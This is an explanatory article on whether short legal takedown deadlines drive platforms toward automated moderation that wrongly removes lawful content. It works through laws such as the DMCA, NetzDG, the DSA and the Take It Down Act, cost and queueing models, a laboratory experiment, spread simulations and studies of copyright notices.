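# Do tight legal takedown deadlines push platforms toward error-prone automated moderation?

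## What a takedown deadline is and what the question asks

A takedown deadline is a fixed legal time limit for an online platform to remove or block content. The period usually begins when a private person complains or a public authority orders the removal. Germany set a 24-hour limit for obviously illegal posts in 2017. The European Union later gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist material, and Italy gives internet companies thirty minutes to block pirated broadcasts of live events. In 2025 and 2026, the United States, India and the United Kingdom adopted deadlines for intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones.

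The argument for fast removal is that a post can reach much of its audience early. *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated the spread of illegal posts across a network drawn from Twitter data and varied how long the posts stayed up. When the average delay was under about nine hours, removal cut both the amount of illegal content in circulation and people's exposure to it by roughly 95 to 100%. When the average delay was a day, exposure fell by only about 60%. The model assumes that users are as likely to reshare a lawful post as an illegal one, which may not hold for a leaked photograph, so the general finding that faster removal reduces exposure more is more reliable than the exact hours.

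Critics of takedown deadlines argue that a company with only hours to act will leave the decision to software, and that the software will delete lawful speech by mistake. This argument has more than one step, and readers can easily take evidence for one step as evidence for the whole argument.

### Notice and takedown

Platforms publish what their users post, mostly without reviewing it first. When a user posts a pirated film or a defamatory accusation, the law has to determine whether the platform is also liable. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (2020), a survey of research on content moderation, describes two elements that most countries' laws share. The platform is immune from claims over its users' unlawful speech as long as it does not get too involved in producing that speech. Once it "knows" about illegal content, however, it must take the content down or face legal consequences. This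 conditional immunity is called a safe harbour.

Platforms usually get that knowledge through a procedure called notice and takedown. Someone who objects to a post sends the platform a notice that identifies the post and explains why it is unlawful, and the platform then removes it or declines to. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) sets out the steps in unusual detail. It lists what a notice must contain, lets the accused user reply with a counter-notice, and penalises people who send notices in bad faith. Countries differ on what counts as knowledge. In some, only a court ruling can oblige a platform to remove a user's speech, while in others the platform has to decide for itself what the law forbids.

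Suppose a restaurant owner complains that a review alleging food poisoning is defamatory. The platform doesn't know whether the customer fell ill. If it deletes a truthful review, it loses one post and perhaps annoys the reviewer, but if it keeps a false one, the owner may sue. Deleting is therefore safer, even if the platform has a month to decide. Some laws strengthen this incentive. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images, protects a platform that removes an image in good faith even if the image turns out to be lawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Any effect of a deadline therefore adds to an existing pressure to remove content.

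### What starts the clock, and what happens when it runs out

What starts the deadline largely determines who has to judge the content. Under the Take It Down Act, it starts with a private notice, a signed request in which the person in the image, or a representative, briefly states a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. No authority has ruled on the request, so the platform must do whatever checking it intends to do within 48 hours. With a removal order, an authority has already judged the content, and the platform mainly has to find and disable it. Doing that within one hour may take less thought than deciding within 24 hours whether a bitter joke amounts to incitement.

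Takedown orders can also be wrong. India lets police officers issue takedown notices (Sinha 2026, *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*). If a platform removes a lawful post because an officer misread the law, that is over-removal, but the error didn't come from a moderation tool.

A platform's own awareness of illegal content can also trigger a duty to act. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to "act expeditiously" once it is aware of such content, but sets no deadline in hours. A fixed deadline would be hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely tell when a platform became aware of the content.

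None of these deadlines covers the time before anyone notices the content. Truong and colleagues estimated how long illegal posts lasted from publication to removal on five platforms. Their basic fit put the median at about 4 days for TikTok, 21 for Facebook and 198 for YouTube, though the fits are rough and another method gave far longer times. Yet most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours in 2024 between notification and action, the only period a shorter deadline can reduce.

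Penalties differ as much as triggers do. A platform that loses safe harbour is exposed to any legal claims arising from the content. In India it can also face fines and criminal liability, according to the law firm Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). Under the Take It Down Act, companies could face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the Act. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) aimed its fines at companies with systemic failures in complaint handling. A platform could therefore take extra time over a hard case, since a single late decision would not normally bring a fine. Taking extra time is riskier under a per-violation penalty, although the American statute punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply", which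 leaves some leeway.

British law combines several sanctions. According to the UK government's press release *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, issued before the bill passed, companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue or have their services blocked. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) adds that anyone who defies a formal decision on intimate images by the regulator, Ofcom, commits a crime.

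| Law | Time limit | What starts the clock | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) | None fixed; "expeditiously" | Copyright holder's notice, or the platform's own awareness | Loss of safe harbour |
| Germany's NetzDG (2017, since replaced by the DSA) | 24 hours for obviously illegal content; generally seven days for other illegal content | Complaint | Fine of up to €50 million for systemic failure |
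| EU Terrorist Content Regulation (2021) | One hour | Removal order from a national authority | Fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic or persistent failure |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | None fixed; "timely" decisions and "expeditious" removal | Notice, or the platform's own awareness | Loss of safe harbour; fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Italy's anti-piracy law (2023) | 30 minutes | Blocking request sent through the regulator's system | Fine of up to 2% of turnover |
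| US Take It Down Act (2025) | 48 hours, known identical copies included | Valid request from the person depicted or a representative | $53,088 per violation |
| India's IT Rules, as amended in 2026 | Three hours; two hours for nudity, intimate images and impersonation | Court order or government notice; for the two-hour limit, a complaint | Loss of safe harbour |
| UK Crime and Policing Act (2026) | 48 hours | Report of an intimate image | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue; criminal liability for defying an Ofcom decision |

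The British duty is too new to have produced much evidence. The trade publication Global Dating Insights reported in *Ofcom strengthens rules on non consensual intimate images* that Ofcom planned to consult on the duty by the end of 2026.

### Counting mistakes

Over-removal is the removal of lawful content in response to legal pressure. Under-removal is leaving unlawful content up. Counting either requires deciding what was lawful, and courts review only a tiny fraction of the posts that platforms handle. A researcher who sorts a sample into legal and illegal makes the same judgement as the platform, often with no more access to the facts. For example, nobody can tell from the text of the restaurant review alone whether it is defamatory.

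Platforms' own rules make the count even less certain. A company is entitled to delete a lawful insult under its terms of service, and might have done so even if no law applied. But *Facts and Where to Find Them* points out that platforms can also ban more speech than the law does in order to simplify their legal work. In that case, a removal that looks voluntary is partly a result of legal pressure. The official records do little to distinguish the two. The DSA requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. Truong and colleagues counted about 487.5 million such statements from Facebook for 2024, of which only 8,613 gave illegality as the ground.

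Removal also hides the evidence from outsiders. Companies' transparency reports give totals that reflect the company's own view of what broke the rules. The best exception is Lumen, a Harvard archive of takedown notices that companies choose to share. The notices list web addresses where the content is often still available, so researchers can judge it for themselves. Most of the archive comes from Google and concerns American copyright, which partly explains why copyright errors are much better documented than errors about hate speech.

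Researchers who don't have the content use indirect measures instead. One is how often users object. Platforms typically report counter-notices for well under 1% of copyright removals, but users who stay silent may have given up. Another measure is how often platforms agree with the people who complain. In the European Commission's first review of its voluntary code on hate speech, platforms removed 28% of the items that expert organisations flagged, and in the second they removed 59%. The Commission called this "important progress", and it may have been, but without the posts nobody outside the platforms could check whether the additional removals were correct.

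When someone has labeled which items are violating, two measures describe how well a reviewer or tool performed. Precision is the share of flagged or removed items that are violating. Recall is the share of all violating items that were flagged or removed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are unlawful, and a tool flags 120 posts, 90 of them unlawful. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. If the platform deletes every flagged post, it removes 30 lawful posts and leaves 10 unlawful ones up. Setting the tool to flag more cautiously would usually spare some of those lawful posts but miss more unlawful ones.

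Precision also depends on how common unlawful posts are among those the tool scans. If the same tool scans 100,000 posts that again contain 100 unlawful ones, it still catches 90. But if it wrongly flags lawful posts at the same rate as before (one in thirty), it now flags 3,330 of them, and precision drops below 3%. Such a mix is realistic. Truong and colleagues, drawing on a study of Facebook and YouTube comments in Germany, France and Sweden, put the illegal share between 0.002% and 0.9%. A tool that does tolerably well on a queue of complaints, where unlawful posts are relatively common, can therefore flag mostly lawful posts when it scans everything.

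### Three kinds of automation

Some of the automation is used by the people who send takedown notices. Copyright holders and their contractors use software to search for suspected copies and send notices in bulk, which can lead to mistakes. For example, one notice was sent on behalf of the musician Usher to have a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *Fall of the House of Usher* removed. The platform's tools played no part in that error. But some large platforms automatically accept notices from senders they trust, so the decision to act on a mistaken notice is fully automated, with no review by a person at the platform.

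Hash matching finds copies of a file that someone has already identified. Ofcom describes it as turning an image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and comparing new uploads with a database of these fingerprints to find the same image or similar versions. The software applies an earlier judgement about legality to each match, so a mistake in the original decision spreads to every copy. A match also cannot show whether the new post is abuse or a news report about the abuse. Hash matching suits the Take It Down Act's deadline because the Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours. In its letter, the FTC goes beyond the Act by suggesting hashing as a way to stop removed images from reappearing.

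A classifier, by contrast, estimates whether content it has not seen before belongs to a category such as hate speech. Critics of error-prone moderation mostly have classifiers in mind, with good reason, because irony, quotation and local slang can change what a sentence means. Evidence about the reliability of classifiers, such as their misreading of satire, is little guide to the reliability of hash matching, and vice versa.

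### What would count as evidence

Critics claim that deadlines lead to automation and that automation leads to mistakes. But even if every moderation tool were excellent, a deadline could still do harm if people had too little time and deleted whatever looked risky.

The most useful evidence that deadlines lead to automation would be a rise in fully automated decisions after a deadline takes effect, in the countries and types of content it covers but not in others. Heavy automation at a platform that faces a deadline proves little, because volume alone is reason enough to automate. Google and other large companies, for example, automated much of their copyright work under the DMCA, which has no fixed time limit. The deadline also has to require faster decisions than the platform already makes. If a platform already answers most notices within a day, a 24-hour rule may change only how it handles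 the hardest ones.

India's new rules make it easy to confuse the effect of a short deadline with the effect of an order to automate. They cut the time for complying with official notices from 36 hours to three, and they also required large platforms to find and block identical copies of removed content automatically. Sinha reports that Meta's restrictions under Indian law then rose more than 130-fold in half a year, an increase Meta attributes to the automated detection of copies. An explicit order to automate would be expected to increase automation whatever the deadline.

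Testing whether automation leads to more mistakes requires comparing software with human reviewers. Lists of absurd machine errors are not enough, because hurried people make absurd errors too. A fair test would give both the same posts, have the people work at the pace the deadline allows, and compare the precision and recall of each. Periods when a platform suddenly had fewer reviewers and relied more on machines come fairly close to this test.

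If over-removal happens without automation, it should appear where people make the decisions. *Notice and takedown in everyday practice*, a 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, found that smaller companies generally had three or fewer people handling notices and reviewed each one individually. Many still said they took content down when they were unsure whether the complaint was valid, as *Facts and Where to Find Them* recounts. This shows that people over-remove under legal pressure, but not that deadlines cause it, because those companies were working under the DMCA, which sets no fixed deadline for takedowns. Evidence that deadlines cause it would be reviewers deleting more lawful posts when they have less time but the same liability.

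All of this depends on comparison with places or periods that had no deadline, and clean comparisons are scarce. If a platform uses one moderation system worldwide, a German deadline also affects moderation in countries without one, so comparing countries understates the deadline's effect. Another option is to compare automation before and after a deadline ends. The DSA replaced the 24-hour rules in Germany and Austria with a duty that has no fixed number of hours, and a fall in automation afterwards would suggest that the old limits had been driving it. No change would be harder to interpret, since a company that has already paid for the software has little reason to switch it off.

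## How a deadline could lead to automation and mistakes

The critics' argument depends on four conditions. A platform must lose more by leaving up an unlawful post than by deleting a lawful one. It must receive more notices than its staff can read before the deadline. It must then give the surplus to software rather than choose another option, and the software must make more mistakes than that option would have. Simple arithmetic shows when this argument holds.

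### Unequal penalties

Suppose a platform must either keep or remove a reported post, and p is the probability that the post is unlawful. Leaving up an unlawful post costs the platform L, in fines, damages or legal fees. Removing a lawful one costs it W, in lost traffic or an annoyed user. Keeping the post then has an expected cost of p × L, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Removal is cheaper when

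p > W / (W + L).

Suppose W and L are both 1. The platform then removes any post that is more likely than not to be unlawful, a threshold of 50%. If L rises to 50 and W stays at 1, the threshold drops to 1/51, or about 2%. The platform now deletes posts that it believes are 97% likely to be lawful, because doing so reduces its own expected losses. W doesn't include the losses to the author or to people who would have read the post.

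*An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) traces over-removal to the same two causes: the platform cannot be certain which posts are harmful, and it does not capture the full benefit of the harmless ones. Under the paper's assumptions, strict liability, which makes a platform pay for harmful posts however careful it was, consistently leads platforms to remove too much.

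The formula has no term for time, so a deadline can affect the decision only by changing one of the existing terms or something the formula leaves out. A fine for lateness raises L, and a hurried review of the post makes the estimate of p less accurate. The formula also leaves out the platform's option to check whether the post is harmful. In a 2023 blog post about the model, Grimmelmann lists three options for the platform: take the post down, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain whether it is harmful.

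With L at 50 and W at 1, consider a notice that has a 20% chance of being valid. Keeping the post costs 10 on average and removing it costs 0.8. If a proper check costs 0.5, checking is the cheapest choice. But if a short deadline requires overtime and night shifts that raise the cost of the check to 1, removing the post unread becomes cheapest, so the deadline causes over-removal even without software. If the check already cost 0.9, the platform would remove the post unread even with a month to decide.

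The weak point in this argument is the assumption that W is small. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model moderation as a commercial decision, in which a platform removes posts to attract users and keep them satisfied. The best policy depends on whether advertising or subscriptions fund the platform. Such a company has reasons to keep some posts and remove others before any law applies. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, note that Google contests many requests to delist search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", sometimes in court. They suggest that gaps in the results would damage the product. Google has a less favourable record on copyright notices, which they think it has weaker commercial reasons to resist.

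L can also be small in practice, even under a law with large maximum fines. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, found that YouTube consistently removed only about a third of reported content. On Facebook and Instagram, removal rates for illegal content fell significantly in early 2025. The Digital Services Act, which applied to these platforms, has no deadline in hours, so the figures don't show what effect a deadline would have. But they are evidence against the idea that large platforms delete whatever anyone complains about. A platform that expects no penalty for wrongly rejecting a single notice may find it cheapest to reject doubtful notices without reading them.

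### More notices than reviewers can read

Now suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a platform always has ten reviewers on duty, each handling 30 notices an hour, and that 3,000 notices arrive at once. Together the reviewers handle 300 notices an hour, so they need ten hours to get through them all.

| Deadline | Notices checked in time | Notices left unread | Reviewers needed to check all of them | Time per notice if ten reviewers check all of them |
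|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3,000 | 0 | 5 | up to 4.8 minutes |
| Three hours | 900 | 2,100 | 34 | 36 seconds |
| One hour | 300 | 2,700 | 100 | 12 seconds |

This platform can easily meet the 24-hour limit. With a three-hour limit, it leaves 70% of the notices unread, and with a one-hour limit, 90%. Whether a deadline is tight therefore depends on how many notices a platform receives and how many people it has to review them.

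The number of reviewers needed also depends on how evenly the notices arrive. If the same 3,000 notices were spread over a day, at 125 an hour, the ten reviewers could meet even the one-hour limit with time to spare. The limit is harder to meet when many notices arrive at once, for instance after a terrorist attack or when a copyright contractor sends a large batch. A platform could employ enough people for the worst hour, but when notices arrived evenly, the hundred reviewers in the last row would each have about two minutes' work in every fifty. Few companies would pay for that if a cheaper method existed. This is probably the best argument that very short deadlines favour automation.

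By contrast, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) conclude in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* that platforms have enough staff to meet European rules on fast removal. They cite estimates of 15,000 moderators for Facebook, 10,000 for YouTube and 1,500 for Twitter, with each person handling 600 to 800 claims a day. For Facebook, that comes to at least nine million claims a day. But the estimates come from a 2020 report, and they already imply a quick pace of 36 to 48 seconds per claim over an eight-hour shift.

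A platform with many moderators can also have too few for a particular language or place. Fifteen thousand moderators are of little use in a sudden dispute in Hungarian if only a handful read the language. Schneider and Rizoiu acknowledge concerns about moderators' native language and knowledge of social context. *QUEST* (2021), which describes a simulator for planning moderation queues, notes a trade-off between giving an item to the best reviewer and getting a quick answer. A difficult post can wait for the right person to start work under a 24-hour limit, but under a one-hour limit it goes to whoever is free.

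*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) models a moderation queue in which software first filters out the clear-cut cases and people then handle the nuanced ones. A platform short of moderators could sensibly work this way, because it reduces delay, which can worsen the harm from a violating post, and still leaves posts that depend on context to people who understand it.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) model that division of labour mathematically in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. In their model, the software uses only a post's general type, such as whether it contains certain words, while a reviewer who opens the post learns how harmful it is. The software decides whether to keep or remove each new post for the time being, whether to queue it for review, and which waiting post a reviewer sees next. The researchers then measure how much worse each policy for making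 these decisions does than an ideal benchmark that respects the limits on staff.

If a platform leaves every decision to software or sends every post to human reviewers, the avoidable loss can grow in proportion to the time a post stays in circulation. Under the policy that Lykouris and Weng propose, the loss grows at most with the square root of that time, so it at most roughly doubles when posts circulate four times as long. The policy sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm from trusting the software's guess about it outweighs the delay it would add for the rest of the queue. As the queue lengthens, fewer posts qualify.

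This supports part of the critics' case. The model contains no legal deadline, but it does imply that an efficient platform leaves more decisions to software when reviewers' time runs short. It gives less support to the claim that automation itself causes mistakes, because a platform that refused to automate would also do badly. Fixed rules work poorly in a surge. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically set two cut-offs on the software's score, remove content above the higher one, keep content below the lower one, and send the rest to human reviewers. When the amount of content between the cut-offs suddenly grows, the cut-offs stay the same and the review queue backs up.

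The model also includes a slower effect. The classifier learns from reviewers' decisions, so it learns nothing from posts that skip review. If a deadline causes many difficult posts to skip review, the classifier may get worse at judging such posts, or at least fail to improve. This is an inference from the model, and no experiment on deadlines has tested it here. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right, which is optimistic when they have 12 seconds per post.

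### What happens to the unread notices

In the earlier example, the three-hour limit leaves 2,100 notices that nobody has time to read. If 20% of them are valid, 420 concern unlawful posts and 1,680 concern lawful ones.

The crudest response is to remove all 2,100 posts unread, which meets the deadline but deletes 1,680 lawful posts. The platform could instead run a classifier and remove only the posts it flags. If the classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 10% of lawful posts, it flags 378 unlawful posts and 168 lawful ones, a precision of about 69%, and misses 42 unlawful posts. Removing 168 lawful posts is a poor result compared with a careful human check, but removing everything would have deleted 1,512 more. Whether automation causes over-removal therefore depends on what the platform would have done without it.

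The other responses need no classifier. The platform can hire reviewers, and 34 of them would clear the pile in three hours. It can hide the disputed posts only in the country whose law set the deadline, which leaves any mistakes in place there but spares readers elsewhere. Or it can drop the feature that attracts the notices, for example by ending live video in that country. This removes no posts, so it would not appear in a count of wrongful removals, but it may prevent more lawful speech than a bad classifier would. Truong and colleagues suggest that a platform could reduce a doubtful post's visibility while somebody assesses it. That would slow the post's spread but would not normally satisfy a law that requires removal within three hours.

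In this example, the number of lawful posts that stay up depends more on the size of the penalty than on the quality of the classifier. About 2.7% of the reported posts that the classifier does not flag are still unlawful (42 out of 1,554). If L is 50 and W is 1, the removal threshold is 2%, so a platform that minimises its own costs would delete every reported post, including those the classifier had cleared. If both costs were 1, the platform would remove only the flagged posts.

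Precision falls sharply if the platform runs the same classifier on every upload. If 0.1% of a million uploads are unlawful, the classifier flags 900 unlawful uploads and 99,900 lawful ones, so its precision is below 1%. The same arithmetic applies to a detector of AI-generated images. These error rates are illustrative. Real tools may do better or worse, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their accuracy.

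Even with L at 50, a flagged upload falls short of the 2% threshold, so under the cost formula the platform has no reason to delete it automatically. Where a safe harbour protects the platform until it learns of a post, L is close to zero before the notice arrives. A deadline that starts with a notice therefore does not by itself push a company to scan all uploads. It might do so indirectly, if the company hopes that catching posts early will prevent another 3,000 notices. Some laws also add a separate duty to find copies of removed content. But critics who conclude that a platform will filter everything because it must answer notices in three hours still need to show why one would lead to the other.

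A platform could also receive fewer bad notices. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* models a platform with an imprecise upload filter and a copyright holder with an equally fallible system for finding infringements. In that model, efficient rules give the copyright holder a reason to consider fair use (lawful use without permission) before sending a notice. They also withdraw the safe harbour from platforms that promptly remove content after a notice, which runs against the usual design of takedown law. Segura Moreiras, one of the paper's authors, writes that existing filters and notice procedures often remove legitimate content and leave infringing content up. In the queue example, if half of the invalid notices never arrived, the queue would shrink from 3,000 notices to 1,800, and ten reviewers could read half of them in three hours instead of less than a third.

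### A laboratory test of over-removal

Fiala and Husovec tested the incentive to remove too much in an experiment where they knew the right answer to every case. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019 and paired them up. One player stood in for the platform and the other for the author of a post, though the instructions mentioned neither. The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" represented taking the post down, and "no" represented keeping it up. Half of the mazes had a solution.

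The payoffs copied the lopsided penalties of real takedown law. Each player began a round with 10 tokens. The author player lost 4 tokens for any takedown, correct or not, and the platform player lost nothing for a wrongful one. Each time the platform player wrongly kept a post up, however, their chance of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. The author player could pay 2 tokens to object, but objections got through a quarter of the time. When an objection got through, the platform player lost a token and could reconsider.

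Everyone played 15 rounds under these rules. In the next 15 rounds, 72 of the students continued as before, while the other 76 gained access to an outside appeals body. An author player whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to appeal. The body always ruled correctly, and if it ruled against the platform player, it reversed the decision and made that player pay the author player 8 tokens.

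| Last 15 rounds | Basic rules | With appeals body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Unlawful posts wrongly kept, share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that drew an objection | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |

Under the basic rules, platform players got 42% of their decisions wrong, and nearly three-quarters of those mistakes were wrongful takedowns. Adding the appeals body changed the mix of mistakes, but the total number of first-round mistakes did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Most of the gain in accuracy came later, when author players appealed and the infallible body corrected the result. The appeals body gave platform players a stronger reason to be careful, but they became more accurate only on the easier mazes, where they got 74% of decisions right, compared with 61% under the basic rules.

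A platform player under the basic rules had almost nothing to lose from a wrongful takedown, so under the cost formula the best choice was to remove the post at the slightest doubt. The students removed posts less often than purely self-interested players would have. They kept the post up in 35% of rounds, and about a third of those decisions were wrong. Some may have believed they had solved the maze, and others may have disliked giving an answer they thought false.

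Fiala and Husovec also report that wrong decisions rose from 28% in the first half to 42% in the second, and that a larger share of them were wrongful takedowns. They read this as players learning to play safe, but harder mazes in the second half may explain part of it. When they later gave the mazes to 48 other students in an online survey, seven of the first 15 were easy for most respondents, compared with only three of the last 15. The comparison between the two groups in the second half is therefore more reliable than the comparison over time.

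The experiment shows that penalties and remedies change how often people remove too much, but it leaves open whether a shorter time limit would, because the 15-second limit applied to both groups. The players also had no software and could not buy more time. Time varied only in the online survey, where some students had 15 seconds per maze and others had 30. Those with more time did significantly better overall, though the sample was small and Fiala and Husovec did not regard the advantage as overwhelming. The survey tested whether people solved the mazes, not whether haste makes them delete more.

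### What faster removal achieves

Truong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what society gains from faster removal. Their Twitter-based network had about 10,000 accounts, with roughly 180 connections each. At every step, a simulated user might write a new post, reshare one from the feed or do nothing, and users preferred to reshare posts that were appealing, recent and popular. Some posts were illegal, and each of these had a constant chance of removal at every step, which the researchers set to produce a chosen average delay. Removal deleted the post from every feed. They ran the simulation 70 times with removal and 70 times without it for each set of conditions.

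Removal cut exposure to illegal content almost entirely when the average delay was nine hours, but by only about 60% when it was a day. At 46 days, removal made almost no difference to how much illegal content was circulating. From platforms' 2024 filings, Truong and colleagues estimated average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube, so three of the five platforms were past 46 days.

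Faster removal therefore helps most within the first day or so, which is where legislators have set their deadlines. But the simulated platform never deletes a lawful post by mistake, so the model includes the benefits to society of faster removal but not the harm from wrongful deletions.

Schneider and Rizoiu got a less dramatic result by modeling posts somewhat like infections, each of which gives rise to others. They assumed that the Digital Services Act sets a 24-hour limit. It sets none, but their calculation works for any 24-hour rule. Using tweets from 2022, they estimated that removal after 24 hours would prevent about 29% of the harmful follow-on posts in a typical discussion under the hashtag #climatescam, and about 13% under #americafirst. To prevent 20% under #americafirst, a platform would have to act within 2.2 hours. How early a deadline falls in a post's spread also depends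 on the platform. According to a study they cite, half of the direct reactions to a tweet come within 24 minutes, whereas on YouTube that takes nearly nine days.

Removal helped more in the more contagious discussion. In the #climatescam discussion, each post led directly to about 0.75 others, each of those led to 0.75 more, and so on, for a total of four posts including the original. If platforms removed every post just early enough to prevent a tenth of the posts it would directly lead to, the total would fall to about 3.1, a cut of 23%. In the #americafirst discussion, where each post led directly to about 0.44 others, the same effort would cut the total by only 7%. Reviewers should therefore start with the posts most likely to spread. A single deadline for all notices makes that harder, because a post that nobody is reading has to come down as fast as one that is going viral.

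Evidence from actual removals supports this. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) tracked public Facebook posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian and built a model to predict how much engagement each would eventually receive. They estimate that Facebook's removals, which were rare, prevented only 24 to 30% of the engagement the removed posts would otherwise have received.

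A shorter legal deadline would not necessarily improve on that, since the deadline runs only from when somebody reports the post. If the first complaint comes 30 days after publication, replacing a 24-hour limit with a one-hour limit means the post stays up for slightly over 30 days instead of 31. Truong and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and note that platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours in Germany and Austria in 2022. They recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases and a thorough review for the rest. To act before a complaint, a platform would have to search for unlawful posts itself, and at the illustrative rates above, more than 99 of every 100 uploads its classifier flagged would be lawful.

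## From 1998: copyright notices under a law with no fixed deadline

The longest record of takedowns comes from American copyright law. Section 512 of the DMCA has governed copyright complaints to online services since 1998, and it sets no time limit in hours. Most of the largest platforms are American and handle complaints from around the world under this law. If they removed lawful material or automated their decisions under it, they did so for some reason other than a fixed deadline.

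### How section 512 works

Suppose a film studio finds a copy of one of its films on a video site. Its notice must identify the film and the copy, say where the copy is, and give a signature and contact details. The studio must also state that the notice is accurate and that it believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. It swears under penalty of perjury only that it is entitled to act for the copyright owner, so a sender who is honestly wrong about infringement risks very little.

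The site keeps its safe harbour if it then removes the copy "expeditiously". If it loses the safe harbour, it could be sued for damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. The site can ignore a notice that doesn't identify the film or the copy. If the notice identifies both but lacks a formal element, such as a signature, the site has to ask the sender for what is missing.

After removing the film, the site must tell the user who posted it. The user can send a counter-notice, which the site passes on to the studio. If the studio does not sue within ten business days, the site can restore the film by the fourteenth. The Act sets no such fixed period for removal. The legal scholar Wendy Seltzer recounts that in October 2008, three weeks before the US presidential election, John McCain's campaign complained that YouTube had removed its videos and insisted on the full wait before restoring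 them. The campaign wanted YouTube to conduct a full legal review of any notice against a candidate's video.

Section 512(f) is supposed to deter false notices by making senders pay damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes, but it covers only losses the victim can prove. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that senders must consider fair use before they complain, but it considered only what the sender believed, not whether that belief was reasonable. After the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, the Copia Institute, a critic of the DMCA, called section 512(f) "toothless" in Techdirt's *Wherein The Copia Institute Updates The Copyright Office On The First Amendment* (2019).

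For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed or interviewed 29 online services and six major senders of notices. The services generally agreed that suing a dishonest sender would be slow, expensive and unlikely to recover much. In the cost formula from the previous section, L can reach $150,000 per work, while W is often close to zero.

### Why so few users object

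According to *Facts and Where to Find Them*, the film studios in the Motion Picture Association of America reported eight counter-notices to complaints about 25,235,151 web addresses. That would mean nearly all the complaints were correct if everyone who did not file a counter-notice agreed with the complaint.

The silence has other explanations. The Act does not require search engines to tell anyone that they have dropped a link, so the page's owner may never find out. Services told Urban and colleagues that the threatening language of a typical notice frightens users. To object, users must also give the sender their name and address, and one service described cases in which allegedly abusive former husbands had filed copyright complaints to try to get that address. In a 2019 survey by Jon Penney, only 34% of 1,296 respondents said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken,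 according to a list of over-removal studies from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

Few counter-notices arrive, and some of those are false. One sender told Urban and colleagues that it had received seven in two years, after sending Google nearly 9,000 takedown notices. Two followed administrative errors by the sender. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew the sender would never sue them there. Researchers have had to read the takedown notices themselves to find the mistakes.

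### What researchers found in the notices

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter read all 876 notices that reached the archive now called Lumen between January 2002 and August 2005. People had written and sent most of them individually. Even so, 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim, for instance because the use looked fair or copyright did not protect the material. Nearly 10% lacked something the Act requires. Over half of the notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors, according to the researchers' summary report, which Copycense (2005) quotes. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society adds that Google had acted on these notices, so the doubtful claims had led to removals.

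By 2013, automated systems were sending nearly all the notices. For the 2016 study, Urban and colleagues, with a team of law students, read a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million that Lumen had archived over six months of 2013. (One notice can contain thousands of requests, each for a single link.) All the requests in the sample appeared to be automated, and nearly all were for Google to remove a link from its web search results.

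In 4.2% of the requests, the link led to something other than the work the sender wanted to protect. HBO's contractor, for example, demanded the removal of an episode of *New Girl* to protect *Girls*. It also tried to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher* by complaining about the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent".

A larger group, 28.4% of requests, had some feature that cast doubt on their validity. The most common problem, found in 10.6% of requests, was a link to a page of search results or a similar list, which made it hard to tell which item the sender meant. In 7.3%, the target was a possible fair use, such as a remix or a cover version.

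These figures measure how many requests were questionable, not how many removals were wrongful. A vague request about a page of pirated films is defective but may harm no lawful speech, and over two-thirds of the requests targeted sites for sharing or finding files. One contractor, MarkMonitor, sent more than 57,000 requests aimed at file-sharing sites that had already shut down. But the researchers also gave senders the benefit of the doubt. In 26% of cases, the material had disappeared before they could look at it, and they counted those requests as valid unless something else suggested a problem.

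Google's compliance rate gives a rough idea of how many doubtful requests succeeded. Google reported granting 97.5% of requests. *The State of the Discordant Union* (Seng, 2014) reports an average rate of 96.2% for senders in Google's trusted programme, who sent about 95% of the requests in the 2013 sample. If those rates still held in 2013, Google refused no more than about 4% of requests, so roughly a quarter of all requests were both doubtful and successful. The plain mismatches also made up about 4% of requests, so Google's refusals could in principle have included nearly all of them.

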